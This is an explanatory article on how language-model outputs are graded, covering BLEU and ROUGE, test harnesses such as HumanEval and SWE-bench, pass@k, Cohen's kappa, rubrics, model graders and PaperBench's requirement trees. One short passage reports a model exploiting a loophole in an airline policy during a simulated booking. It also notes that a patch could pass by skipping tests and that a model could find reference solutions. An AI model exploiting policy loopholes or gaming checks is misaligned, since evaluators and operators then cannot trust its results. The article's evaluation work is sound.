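# Scoring long-form and code outputs from language models: test harnesses, rubrics and model graders

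## How a model's output can be graded

Language models are computer programs that produce text in reply to a request, and people use them to write software, reports and answers to practical questions. To find out how well a model does such work, researchers and developers give it a set of tasks, called a benchmark or an evaluation, and grade its outputs. A grader is whatever turns an output into a verdict, such as pass or fail, or into a score.

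A task with one short answer is easy to grade. A few lines of code can compare a model's choice of "B" with the key to a multiple-choice test. No such key exists for a program or for three paragraphs of advice. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls evaluations "open-ended" when they have many possible correct responses, often in areas where objective criteria are hard to define. The paper is by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

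### Why comparison with a reference text fails

Take a small programming task: write a function that returns the median of a non-empty list of numbers. The median is the middle value once the numbers stand in order, or the average of the two middle values if their count is even. The task comes with a reference solution, a known correct answer:

```python
def median(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    n = len(s)
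    return (s[(n - 1) // 2] + s[n // 2]) / 2
```

A model replies with this instead:

```python
import statistics
median = statistics.median
```

Both programs are correct, although they have no line in common; the second uses Python's standard library to compute the median. Changing just one word in the reference solution, `sorted` to `list`, makes it wrong. The changed program copies the numbers without sorting them, so for the list 3, 1, 2 it returns 1 when the median is 2.

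Shared wording is also a poor guide to whether a prose answer is correct. Suppose someone asks whether reheating makes cooked rice safe after a night on the kitchen counter. Two correct answers are "No, because bacteria in the rice can leave a toxin that heat does not destroy" and "Throw it away. The microwave may kill the germs, but their poison stays." They have almost no words in common. Changing "does not destroy" to "destroys" in the first answer keeps nearly every word, but it makes the claim about the toxin false and could lead someone to eat unsafe rice.

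For years researchers scored text by word overlap. *Execution-Based Evaluation for Open-Domain Code Generation* (2022) describes the two best-known scores, BLEU and ROUGE. BLEU counts the short runs of words that an output shares with one or more references. ROUGE, which comes from text summarization, puts more weight on how much of the reference appears in the output. Neither score separates harmless differences in wording from ones that make the output wrong. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found that wrong programs often had higher BLEU scores than right ones. On long answers, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, got a better ROUGE score than one published system by copying the question five times without answering it.

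### Tests, rubrics and model graders

Code can be graded by running it instead of comparing texts. A test harness is software that sets up an environment, calls the generated function with chosen inputs, compares the results with the expected ones and records the verdict. The verdict doesn't depend on how the program is written. Chen and colleagues argued for this approach partly because human developers already judge code this way, usually requiring new code to pass tests before it joins a project.

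Tests check a program only on the inputs they include. If the only test for the median function is the list 1, 2, 3, the faulty program passes because that list is already sorted. Tests can also be too strict. For the same list, the reference solution returns 2.0 and the library version returns 2, which are equal as numbers. A test that compares the printed text would fail the library version even though the task didn't require either format. A test suite that checks results also doesn't measure readability, speed or security unless its author adds checks for them.

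Tests are of little use for the rice answer. A program could search it for the word "toxin", but that word occurs in the true sentence and in the false one. Here a grader can work from a rubric, a list of criteria that usually belongs to one task. A rubric for the rice question might ask whether the answer

- states that reheating does not make the rice safe;
- explains that bacteria in the rice can form a toxin;
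- advises the reader to chill leftovers promptly in future.

Someone reads the answer and decides whether it meets each criterion. The wording doesn't matter, which solves the problem with BLEU and ROUGE. But the grader doesn't mark anything the list omits, so an answer could meet all three criteria, falsely add that a night in the freezer removes the toxin, and still get full marks. A plain count also gives every criterion equal weight. An answer that explains the toxin and recommends chilling, but says thorough reheating makes the rice safe, meets two of the three criteria and scores 67%, even though following it could make the reader ill for a day.

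Rubrics can also be scales. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes these as sets of scoring levels, each with explicit conditions, much as a teacher might mark an essay from 1 to 6. Either kind of rubric needs a reader to apply it, and experts are slow and expensive, so some evaluations use a model grader (also called an LLM judge or autograder), a language model that judges another model's output. The grader receives the task and the output, often with a rubric or a reference answer, and writes a verdict, sometimes with reasons. It may mark one output on its own ("pointwise" grading) or pick the better of two ("pairwise").

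A model grader can recognize that "their poison stays" and "heat does not destroy the toxin" mean the same thing, and that calling the statistics library is a sound way to get a median. But without tools, it reads code without running it, and can easily miss one wrong word in four lines. On the rice question, it relies on what it learned about food safety in training or on what the rubric supplies. Its grades can also be affected by features unrelated to correctness. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) lists a preference for the grader's own writing and sensitivity to the length and order of answers.

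Many evaluations combine these methods. According to Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, evaluations of coding systems typically use tests to check correctness and a model with a rubric to assess overall code quality. The guide treats human graders as the standard for calibrating model graders, but human graders can be unreliable too. The volunteers who compared long answers for Krishna and colleagues, mostly computer science students, reported that they often did not know the subject well enough to judge correctness, and that judging paragraph-length answers was hard work, especially when an answer was partly right.

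### False acceptance and false rejection

A pass-or-fail grader can pass a wrong output (false acceptance), as the one-test suite does with the faulty median function, or fail a right one (false rejection), as the test on printed text does with the library version.

People sometimes disagree about which outputs are right. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5, working on a simulated flight booking, found a loophole in the airline's policy and failed the evaluation as written, although its solution served the customer better. From the customer's side, the failing grade is a false rejection, but an airline might consider it correct. Error rates are meaningful only once someone has decided what counts as right, which in practice usually means adopting experts' verdicts.

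Suppose an expert and a grader mark the same 100 outputs, and the expert's verdicts are correct. The expert marks 85 outputs right and 15 wrong. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| | Output is right (85) | Output is wrong (15) |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader passes it (90)** | 80 correct acceptances | 10 false acceptances |
| **Grader fails it (10)** | 5 false rejections | 5 correct rejections |

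### Why 85% agreement can mean little

The grader in the table agrees with the expert on 80 + 5 = 85 outputs out of 100. A grader that passed every output without reading it would agree just as often, because 85 of the outputs are right.

Balanced accuracy exposes the trick. It is the average of the grader's accuracy on right outputs and its accuracy on wrong outputs, each worked out separately:

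balanced accuracy = ½ × (80/85 + 5/15) = ½ × (0.94 + 0.33) = 0.64

The grader that passes everything scores ½ × (1 + 0) = 0.5, the same as a coin toss. A perfect grader scores 1.

Cohen's kappa, written κ, deals with the problem by subtracting the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.85 in the example. The chance level p_e is the agreement to expect if both sides kept their overall pass rates but handed out verdicts independently of each other. The grader passes 90% of outputs and the expert 85%, so both would pass the same output 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of the time. Both would fail it 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5% of the time. Together that makes p_e = 0.78, and

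κ = (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.07 / 0.22 ≈ 0.32

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The grader that passes everything gets 0. In this example, 85% agreement is only about a third of the possible improvement over chance. A common convention labels values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair" and from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but these cut-offs have no theoretical basis.

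Researchers disagree about which figure to put first. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, want kappa or a similar statistic as the main figure instead of raw agreement. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, object that kappa measures consistency between two sources of labels, whereas someone choosing a grader wants accuracy against the truth. They also point out that kappa depends on the proportion of outputs that are wrong. If the grader in the example still passed 94% of right outputs and failed 33% of wrong ones, but only 2 outputs in 100 were wrong, raw agreement should rise to about 93% and kappa fall to about 0.13, while balanced accuracy would stay at 0.64.

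Collot and colleagues have the better case for balanced accuracy when the reference verdicts can be trusted. Kappa is the more natural choice for comparing two fallible graders when no trusted verdicts are available, provided the report also states how many outputs passed. Neither measure shows whether a grader is too lax or too harsh, and a balanced accuracy of 0.64 could come from either. That difference matters more than the average for many purposes, so it is worth also reporting how often the grader passes bad outputs and how often it fails good ones.

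### The same verdict twice, and the right verdict

A model grader may pass an answer once and fail the identical answer the next time, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes repeatability as the extent to which a fixed judge returns the same verdict on identical responses under nominally identical conditions. Other papers call this reliability or test-retest reliability.

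A grader is valid if its scores reflect what it was meant to measure, and a repeatable grader can still be invalid. The median suite whose only test is the list 1, 2, 3 is perfectly repeatable, but it passes the faulty program every time. Norman and colleagues give an equivalent example for model graders. A judge that always picks whichever answer comes first is completely consistent, but it is also as biased as a judge can be.

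*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) uses a distinction from the social sciences, where random errors lower reliability and systematic errors lower validity. Running a grader several times and taking the majority verdict reduces random error, if the grader is right more than half the time on that output. It doesn't reduce systematic error, and the consistent results may make that error look like a solid finding.

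Validity also depends on the claim a score has to support. Passing a test suite may be good evidence that a function returns correct medians but poor evidence that a software team would want the code. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of guiding questions for users of model graders, treats a score as valid only in relation to a defined concept. The usual check is to compare automatic verdicts with human ones on a representative sample, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises. Chehbouni and colleagues warn that this check inherits every fault in the human verdicts. If the people who marked the sample had vague instructions or understood "fluent" in different ways, close agreement with them is weak evidence that the automatic verdicts are valid.

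### What each kind of evidence can show

No single kind of study can establish whether a grader is trustworthy. Theoretical analysis calculates how assumed rates of false acceptance and false rejection would affect a score. It can show how much a given error rate matters, but not how often real graders err. In an expert audit, specialists review tasks, tests and failed outputs and decide whether each verdict was fair. An audit can explain exactly what went wrong, but if the auditors start with tasks that look suspicious, the share of faults they find may not hold for the whole benchmark. Agreement studies compare a model grader's verdicts with those of experts on the same outputs. They measure how often the two agree, but this includes cases where both make the same mistake.

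Controlled experiments are better at finding causes. A researcher plants a known error in a correct answer, adds tests to a suite, swaps the order of two answers or raises the weight of one criterion, and then checks whether the verdict or score changes. Planting an error has the advantage that the researcher knows the right verdict in advance, but planted errors may be easier or harder to catch than the ones models make on their own.

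Comparing scores with professionals' decisions comes closest to testing them for the use people want to make of them. If the maintainers of a software project would reject most of the code that passed the tests, the pass rate overstates how much usable work the model does, even if the tests are repeatable. Maintainers also reject code over style or their plans for the project, which a test suite may never have been meant to cover, so the reasons for each rejection matter as much as the number of rejections.

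## How a test harness scores code

### One function at a time

HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems that OpenAI released in 2021, provides the easiest example of how a harness works. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because their models had trained on much of the code on GitHub, a code-sharing website, and that code includes solutions to many published exercises.

Each HumanEval problem gives the model the first line of a function and a description of what it should do. In one problem, the function must return the sum of the odd numbers in even positions of a list. Positions count from zero, so for the list 5, 8, 7, 1 the function should add 5 and 7 and return 12. The model writes the rest of the function, and the harness runs it against the problem's tests. There are 7.7 tests per problem on average, and the function must pass all of them.

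Code that nobody has read may be faulty or malicious, and running it could delete files or contact other machines. Chen and colleagues therefore ran each program in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that protects the host computer and blocks almost all network traffic.

A harness also needs a time limit, because without one it could never score a program stuck in a loop. Chen and colleagues allowed three seconds on a separate set of coding-competition problems. Their model solved 25.0% of the introductory problems with 1,000 attempts at each. Counting programs that ran out of time but gave no wrong answer would have raised that figure to 27.8%.

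### Several attempts at one task

A model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next, so researchers often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests. Generating only k programs per problem and checking whether any pass gives an estimate that varies a lot from one run to the next. Chen and colleagues instead generated n = 200 programs per problem, for values of k up to 100, and counted the number c that passed. They then calculated the probability that a random choice of k programs from the n would include at least one that passed.

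There are C(n, k) ways to choose k programs from n, where C(n, k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!). A choice contains no passing program only if all k come from the n − c failures, which can happen in C(n − c, k) ways. So for one problem

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and the benchmark score is the average over all problems. Suppose 3 of 10 programs pass, and k is 5. Then C(7, 5) = 21 and C(10, 5) = 252, which gives

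1 − 21/252 = 0.917

A tempting shortcut is to treat the observed pass rate, 3/10, as the model's true chance of success:

1 − (1 − 0.3)^5 = 0.832

This would be correct if the true chance, p, were 0.3, but 0.3 is only an estimate from ten programs. The chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. Underestimating p raises this chance by more than overestimating p by the same amount lowers it. On average, the shortcut therefore overstates the chance of failure and understates pass@k.

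The bias is easier to see in a smaller case, where a model solves a problem exactly half the time and generates just two programs. Its true pass@2 is 1 − 0.5² = 0.75.

| Programs that pass | How often this happens | Shortcut | Counting formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| **Average** | | **0.625** | **0.75** |

The counting formula is right on average for any n of at least k. Any k of the n programs are k independent attempts, so they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and averaging over every choice of k programs doesn't change that. The shortcut is equivalent to drawing programs with replacement, so one failed program can be counted several times among the k. Chen and colleagues found that the gap remained even when n was more than five times k.

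Their largest model scored 28.8% with one attempt and 72.3% with 100. Reaching the second score requires a way to identify a working program among the attempts, which the hidden tests provided here. A programmer without those tests might have to read dozens of wrong programs before finding one that works.

For work that has to succeed every time, the probability that all k attempts pass, written pass^k, is more useful than pass@k. The same counting argument gives C(c, k) / C(n, k). With 3 passes in 10, pass@2 is 0.533 but pass^2 is 3/45 = 0.067, and pass^5 is zero because only three programs passed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) recommends considering both, with pass@k as an optimistic bound and pass^k as a pessimistic one.

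### From a function to a repository

Fixing a bug in real software usually means changing a few lines among hundreds of thousands. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built 2,294 such tasks for *SWE-bench* from 12 Python projects on GitHub. They started with about 90,000 pull requests, which are changes that programmers propose to a project's maintainers. They kept those that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved a reported problem (an "issue") and that changed the project's tests. They used each pull request's changes to test files as the hidden tests and its remaining changes as the reference solution, or gold patch. A patch is a file listing the lines to add and remove.

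The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code, or repository, as it stood before the fix. It doesn't see the tests. When it has produced a patch, the harness works through these steps:

1. Restore the old state of the code, removing any earlier changes.
2. Start the environment that matches that version of the project, and install the project in it.
3. Add the hidden tests.
4. Apply the model's patch. If it doesn't fit, try to repair its formatting, and give a score of zero if that fails too.
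5. Run the test files and save everything they print in a log.
6. Read each test's result from the log and compare it with the list of tests that must pass.

The first version of the SWE-bench harness used conda environments, which keep separate sets of Python packages on one machine. In June 2024 it moved to Docker containers. A container holds its own copy of the system files and packages a program needs and separates the program from the rest of the machine. Starting a fresh container for each patch also prevents one evaluation from affecting the next.

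Jimenez and colleagues chose the required tests by running the hidden tests before and after applying the reference solution. Tests that failed before and passed after are "fail-to-pass" tests, which check that the patch fixes the issue. Tests that passed both times are "pass-to-pass" tests, which check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

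To see why a harness needs both, suppose a project contains the faulty median function from earlier, which copies its list without sorting it. A user reports that the median of 3, 1, 2 comes out as 1. The reference solution sorts the copy. A model's solution sorts the original list instead, which gives the right median but also reorders the caller's data.

| Test | Old code | Reference solution | Model's patch |
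|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 3, 1, 2 is 2 | fail | pass | pass |
| Median of 1, 2, 3 is 2 | pass | pass | pass |
| Median of 1, 2, 3, 4 is 2.5 | pass | pass | pass |
| The list 3, 1, 2 keeps its order | pass | pass | **fail** |

The first test is fail-to-pass and the other three are pass-to-pass. The model has fixed the reported bug but introduced another, perhaps a worse one if the numbers were listed in the order they were measured. The harness marks the task as unresolved.

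### Turning a log into a verdict

Test programs print their results in different formats, so the harness needs a separate parser, the code that reads the results, for each format. SWE-bench's *Harness API* documents the current code, which also has rules for results that are neither a clear pass nor a clear failure. If a patch causes a fail-to-pass test to be skipped, the test counts as failed, since otherwise a patch could be scored as resolving an issue by preventing its test from running. A skipped pass-to-pass test doesn't count against the patch. A missing test counts as failed in most projects, but in six JavaScript projects it counts as passed, and the harness checks the log for evidence that the tests ran at all.

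The harness also checks the exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes, with zero meaning success. If the test command returns a nonzero code but the log contains no failed test, the harness rejects the run. *SWE-Factory* (2025), a system for building such benchmarks automatically, skips the parsers and uses only exit codes to decide whether a run passes. The results agreed with manual inspection in every case its developers checked. Exit codes are simpler to use than parsers, but they don't identify which test failed.

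### Why one failed test is enough

SWE-bench sorts results into full, partial and no resolution, and only full resolution counts towards the score. A resolution is partial if the patch passes all the pass-to-pass tests and some, but not all, of the fail-to-pass tests. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) notes that the headline score does not distinguish between partial fixes, patches that break something else and attempts that produce no valid patch.

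Awarding the share of tests passed would be less strict, but it would give a model credit for doing nothing. In the median example, the old code already passes three of the four tests, so a model that changed nothing would score 75%. On a task with one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, it would score 51/52, or 98%.

Giving partial credit only for fail-to-pass tests, and only when nothing else breaks, avoids that absurdity. But about 60% of SWE-bench tasks have a single fail-to-pass test, so a partial score is impossible. When a task has more, the share passed depends on how the project's developers happened to divide up their tests, so a mistake that fails twenty tests may be less serious than one that fails a single test.

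Partial credit is useful when almost every attempt fails. Chen and colleagues note that the team that created the competition problems reported the share of tests passed because so few programs were fully correct that the strict score was noisy, but they reported only the strict score in their own work. The strict score is the better headline figure because a half-working fix generally can't go into a product, but publishing the partial results beside it takes little effort and helps developers see what went wrong.

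All-or-nothing scoring doesn't distinguish minor errors from serious ones. A patch fails if it fails any required test, so a misspelled error message can result in the same score as lost data.

### What else can change the result

A verdict depends on the machine and software around the code, though it should depend only on the code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) mentions tests in the original SWE-bench that could fail because of the operating system or Python version. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, note that environments drift as outside packages change after a benchmark's release.

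Some tests are flaky, meaning that they can pass on one run and fail on the next with the same code. Flaky tests are a bigger problem when a patch must pass every test. If each of 52 tests wrongly fails once in a thousand runs, independently of the others, a correct patch has about a 5% chance of being rejected. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), a harder benchmark with the same basic design, ran each set of tests three times and dropped any test with inconsistent results. That catches very flaky tests, but a test that fails once in a hundred runs would survive the screening 97% of the time.

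In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) measured how often verdicts change when the patch stays the same. They reran 1,929 evaluations from one research project's archive, three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of one. Only two gave inconsistent verdicts across the ordinary reruns. In 23 other cases, all six reruns contradicted the archived verdict. Seven of these followed a revision to the list of required tests. Nine involved tests that fetch a web page, which the researchers' offline containers couldn't reach. The remaining seven had no clear cause and did not recur on a second machine. Rebuilding the container images changed 16 verdicts, or 0.83%.

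Scores vary much more when the model makes a new attempt. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* describes 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that software engineers had checked. Scores from single runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run the researchers picked. Most of the noise in these benchmarks therefore seems to come from models writing different patches. Averaging several new attempts per task will reduce that noise, but grading the old patches again won't.

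Every model in a comparison also has to get the same number of attempts per task. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports that GPT-4 resolved 17.9% of a 300-task subset of SWE-bench with one attempt per task, and 32.7% when a task counted as resolved if any of six attempts succeeded. A leaderboard that mixed the two methods would show a large improvement even though the model was the same.

Limits on memory and time affect the model's work as well as the grading. In Terminal-Bench, a model works through a computer's command line, installing packages and running programs before the harness tests the result. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compares one Claude model's results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. Under the strictest setting, the system killed a container as soon as it exceeded its limit, and infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of attempts.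 With no limit, these errors fell to 0.5% and the success rate was 6 percentage points higher.

Fewer crashes explain only part of that gain. Up to about three times the specified resources, the extra headroom mainly prevented crashes in attempts that would have failed anyway, and scores changed no more than they would by chance. Above that level, it made new approaches possible, such as installing large software packages instead of writing the mathematics from scratch. A tight memory limit rewards economical programming, which may be worth measuring, but then the limit is part of the task and evaluators should report it. On SWE-bench, giving the model five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. Terminal-Bench has since adopted Anthropic's approach in version 4.0. Its developers ran tasks with ample resources, then chose limits that don't affect the final scores.

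The agent software makes an even bigger difference. This program, also called a scaffold, passes a model's commands to the computer and returns the results. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety tested GPT-5.4-mini with two such programs. The model scored 38.3% with Terminus-2, which offers only a command line, and 50.7% with OpenAI's own Codex software. Because such scores depend on both the model and its agent software, Epoch AI, a research organization, reports Terminal-Bench results for each combination.

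Evaluators try to keep a model from finding the reference solution while it works, because a model that finds it could pass the tests without being able to solve the task.

Evaluators also have to decide what to do when the environment breaks. SWE-bench's harness flags likely infrastructure failures but still counts the task as unresolved, so that every model's score covers the same number of tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* instead leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its machines. Leaving out those 16 would have changed GPT-5 Mini's score on the benchmark's public leaderboard only from 59.9% to 59.8%, but in principle the exclusion could shift a score by as much as 3.2 points.

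### Checking the harness itself

Evaluators can check a harness before using it by grading two programs whose correct verdicts they know. The reference solution must pass and the unmodified code must fail. SWE-bench's *Quick Start Guide* includes a run named "validate-gold" for the first check. Because of flaky tests, Ding and colleagues required three passes and three failures before they accepted a task.

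Running the reference solutions through a harness can uncover serious faults in it. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) tested its own evaluator on the reference solutions to 50 SWE-bench tasks, and the evaluator failed 23 of them every time. A model that reproduced every reference solution would have scored 54%, and anyone who saw only that score would have blamed the model.

The unmodified code also has to fail for the right reason. A test may fail at first only because it calls a function that the reference solution introduces. A model that fixes the bug but names its function differently will then fail too. Jimenez and colleagues removed tasks whose logs showed signs of this problem, and *SWE-Factory* warns that such tasks can underestimate a model's ability. SWE-Bench Pro instead gives the model the names that the tests use.

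Even a harness that passes both checks may accept wrong code. The four tests for the median function are an example. The reference solution passes them and the old code fails, so the suite is valid by this standard. Now suppose a model replaces the function with one that returns the average:

```python
def median(xs):
    return sum(xs) / len(xs)
```

The function passes all four tests because the average and the median are the same for every list they use. For the list 1, 2, 9, it returns 4, but the median is 2. Real test suites have similar gaps. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) found that nearly all models' pass rates fell after its researchers added many more tests to HumanEval.

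The checks also don't show that other correct solutions will pass. Ding and colleagues chose 11 SWE-Bench Pro tasks whose reference solutions change the version of an outside package. They graded patches without network access, supplying only the packages that the reference solution needed. The reference solution passed on all 11 tasks, but six of 15 model-written patches that had passed under normal conditions failed. All six passed once the researchers supplied the packages those patches used. The team picked these tasks because this problem was likely, so six in 15 is not an estimate of how often it happens. The tests themselves can also be too narrow, as OpenAI found when it audited SWE-bench Verified.

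Ding and colleagues also recommend that anyone who changes a grading setup rerun the reference solution along with different solutions that the old setup accepted. This takes only computer time and can catch new false rejections that rerunning the reference alone would miss. Because the check relies on the old verdicts, it can't find correct solutions that the tests have always rejected. To find those, someone with the necessary skill has to read the task, the tests and the failed patch and judge whether the patch should have passed.

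## How long answers are graded against a rubric

Judging a long answer also takes a skilled reader, but a rubric lets an expert make many of the decisions before any model has answered. In the earlier rice example, someone has left cooked rice on the counter overnight and asks whether frying it will make it safe to eat.

### From a first draft to a score

The expert starts by listing what a good answer must contain and what it must avoid. A first draft might say that the answer tells the reader to throw the rice away, explains the toxin and how to store rice, and gives no dangerous advice. A colleague who reviews this draft should object to the last two items. The second combines two requirements, so graders will disagree about how to mark an answer that explains the toxin but doesn't mention storage. The third works only if the grader already knows which advice is dangerous.

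The expert then splits and rewrites the items until each makes one claim that a grader can check. Suppose two models have answered the question:

- **Answer A:** "Throw it away. Bacteria may have made a toxin in the rice overnight, and frying won't destroy it."
- **Answer B:** "Bacteria multiply in rice at room temperature, and some of them make a toxin that survives frying. If the rice smells fine, though, fry it until it is steaming hot. Next time, put leftovers in the fridge within an hour."

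A model grader reads each answer and marks every criterion as met or not met.

| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the reader not to eat the rice | met | not met |
| States that bacteria in the rice can make a toxin | met | met |
| States that frying or reheating does not destroy the toxin | met | met |
| Advises refrigerating leftover rice within two hours | not met | met |
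| Does not suggest judging the rice by smell or taste | met | not met |
| **Score** | **4/5 = 80%** | **3/5 = 60%** |

With equal weights, the score is the share of criteria that the answer meets. Answer B could make someone ill and still gets 60%, which is why many rubrics use unequal weights and penalties. Even with equal weights, a topic counts for more if the rubric splits it into several criteria. The toxin accounts for two of the five marks here only because the expert wrote two criteria about it.

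*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) gives some rules for writing criteria. Each criterion should have a clear condition for passing, test a single requirement, and make sense without outside sources or the other criteria. These rules matter because the paper's model grader receives only the answer and one criterion, not the question. It couldn't apply "recommends the correct storage time", because the criterion doesn't give the time.

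*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains rubrics written this way for 101 tasks for "deep research" systems, which search the web and write reports of several thousand words. One expert wrote each task and its criteria, a second reviewed them and sent them back until both were satisfied, and a third made a final check. Some criteria cover points that the task doesn't mention but an informed reader would expect, such as the side effects of a medical treatment. The benchmark has 2,593 criteria, between 20 and 43 per task, and took more than 2,800 hours to create, or about 28 hours per task. The experts had strong scientific or technical backgrounds and chose topics they knew, but they weren't necessarily specialists, so their rubrics may lack points that a specialist would have included.

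The wording of the criteria also affects the marks. Sharma and colleagues compared model graders' marks with human ones on an agreement scale from 0 to 1. Adding a few examples of acceptable content to the criteria raised agreement by 0.01 to 0.04, while having a language model expand the criteria lowered it by 0.15 to 0.22. They conclude that automated expansion can't replace expert editing. But they asked the model for a single sentence of about 100 words, with extra examples and definitions, which is likely to turn one checkable claim into several. The experiment is therefore good evidence against long criteria, but much weaker evidence against letting a model help with the wording.

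### Choices that affect cost and quality

A rubric can be general or task-specific. A general rubric takes less work to write because one version serves every task. Dev and colleagues, for example, had models grade 235 school essays on a single six-level scale for persuasive writing. This works when the same qualities matter in every answer, but a criterion such as "is factually accurate" doesn't tell a grader which facts to check in an answer about rice.

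A task-specific rubric gives the grader the relevant facts, but an expert has to write a new one for each task. This takes less work per answer when many people answer the same question. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested their grading software on part of a collection of 1,240 student answers to four chemistry exam questions, and the whole collection needed only 27 criteria. Criteria can also come from existing publications. According to *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the ResearchQA benchmark has 21,400 research questions with about 7.5 criteria each, and some of the criteria come from survey articles by experts.

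**Yes/no or graded marks.** The graders in ResearchRubrics could mark a criterion as partially satisfied, which earned half a point. For example, an answer that recommends refrigerating rice but gives no time limit could get half the storage mark. Treating partial marks as failures lowered the scores of the three systems by 6 to 8 percentage points without changing their ranking.

Agreement between model and human graders was about 0.2 higher with two marks than with three. Some of that difference is expected because a third option leaves more room to disagree, but graders also seem to interpret "partially" differently. Splitting the storage criterion into "refrigerate the rice" and "do so within two hours" gives the same partial credit and leaves less to the grader's judgment. Yes/no marks are therefore the better default for facts. A scale suits qualities that come in degrees, such as how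 natural a reply sounds, if the rubric describes each level.

Autorubric also allows the verdict "cannot assess", and the evaluator has to decide how it affects the score. Suppose an answer meets three of five criteria and fails one, and the grader can't assess the last. The score is 75% (3/4) if the evaluator skips that criterion and 60% (3/5) if they count it as a failure.

A model grader can mark the whole rubric in one call or each criterion in a separate call. Autorubric makes separate calls because a good or bad impression on one point can influence the marks for others, which is called the halo effect in human grading. The grader must then reread the answer for each criterion. The reports that Google's Gemini wrote for ResearchRubrics averaged about 12,000 tokens, the pieces of words that models process. Grading one report of that length on 26 criteria means reading more than 300,000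 tokens.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), Rao and Callison-Burch compared grading all criteria in a single call with grading each criterion in a separate call. They used three low-priced models and 1,021 texts, including essays, exam answers and chatbot replies. Grading criteria separately took 4.9 times as many calls but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, because most of the expense came from the text the graders wrote, and both methods required a verdict and an explanation for every criterion. In 27 accuracy comparisons, the single call was significantly better in two and significantly worse in two, and most of the rest showed little difference.

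Dev and colleagues also found no clear winner when they graded biology answers with 1 to 22 criteria each. Three smaller models were more accurate with separate calls and two larger ones with a single call, but most of the differences were within the margin of error. A single call is a sensible default for a strong grader and a short rubric. Rao and Callison-Burch's texts averaged about five criteria each, so their result may not hold for rubrics with dozens or hundreds.

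A reference answer can help a grader that lacks knowledge of the subject. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) cites research in which references improved the grading of free-form answers. But the grader may also mark down good answers because they differ from the reference. Sharma and colleagues left references out to avoid that bias.

Expert answers aren't always good standards either. Tkachenko and colleagues found that expert-written sample answers in HealthBench, a medical benchmark, did not score highly on the benchmark's own expert-written rubrics. A reference answer adds little if the criteria already state the necessary facts, as they do for the rice question.

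### PaperBench's tree of requirements

Some tasks need far more than 40 criteria. In *PaperBench* (2025), Starace, Jaffe and colleagues gave AI agents a machine-learning paper and asked them to reproduce its experiments by writing code from scratch. A fresh computer then ran the code, and a model grader examined the code, the log and the results. The benchmark's rubrics contain 8,316 criteria across 20 papers.

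Each rubric is a tree. At the top is the whole task, reproducing the paper's main contributions. Below it come the individual contributions, and below each of those the narrower requirements that together fulfil it. The writers kept splitting requirements until an expert familiar with the paper could check each one in less than 15 minutes. The requirements at the ends of the branches are the leaves, and the grader marks only these, each as met or not met. A leaf belongs to one of three types:

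- **Code Development:** the source code appears to implement something correctly.
- **Execution:** a particular step ran when the fresh computer executed the code.
- **Result Match:** the output reproduces a particular finding of the paper.

A submission that matches every result has replicated the paper, but a rubric with only Result Match leaves would give little credit for unfinished work. If the rubric had only Code Development leaves, the score would depend on the grader finding every bug by reading the code.

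Scores move up the tree one level at a time. A met leaf scores 1 and an unmet leaf 0. Every requirement above the leaves gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it:

score of parent = Σ (weight × score of child) / Σ weights

The score at the top is the final result. Here is a small invented tree with equal weights:

```
Paper reproduced                          0.50
├── New training method implemented       0.50
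│   ├── model code is correct             1
│   └── training code is correct          0
├── Method run on eight datasets          1.00
│   └── one leaf per dataset              1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1
└── Results match the paper               0.00
    ├── new method is more accurate       0
    └── new method is faster              0
```

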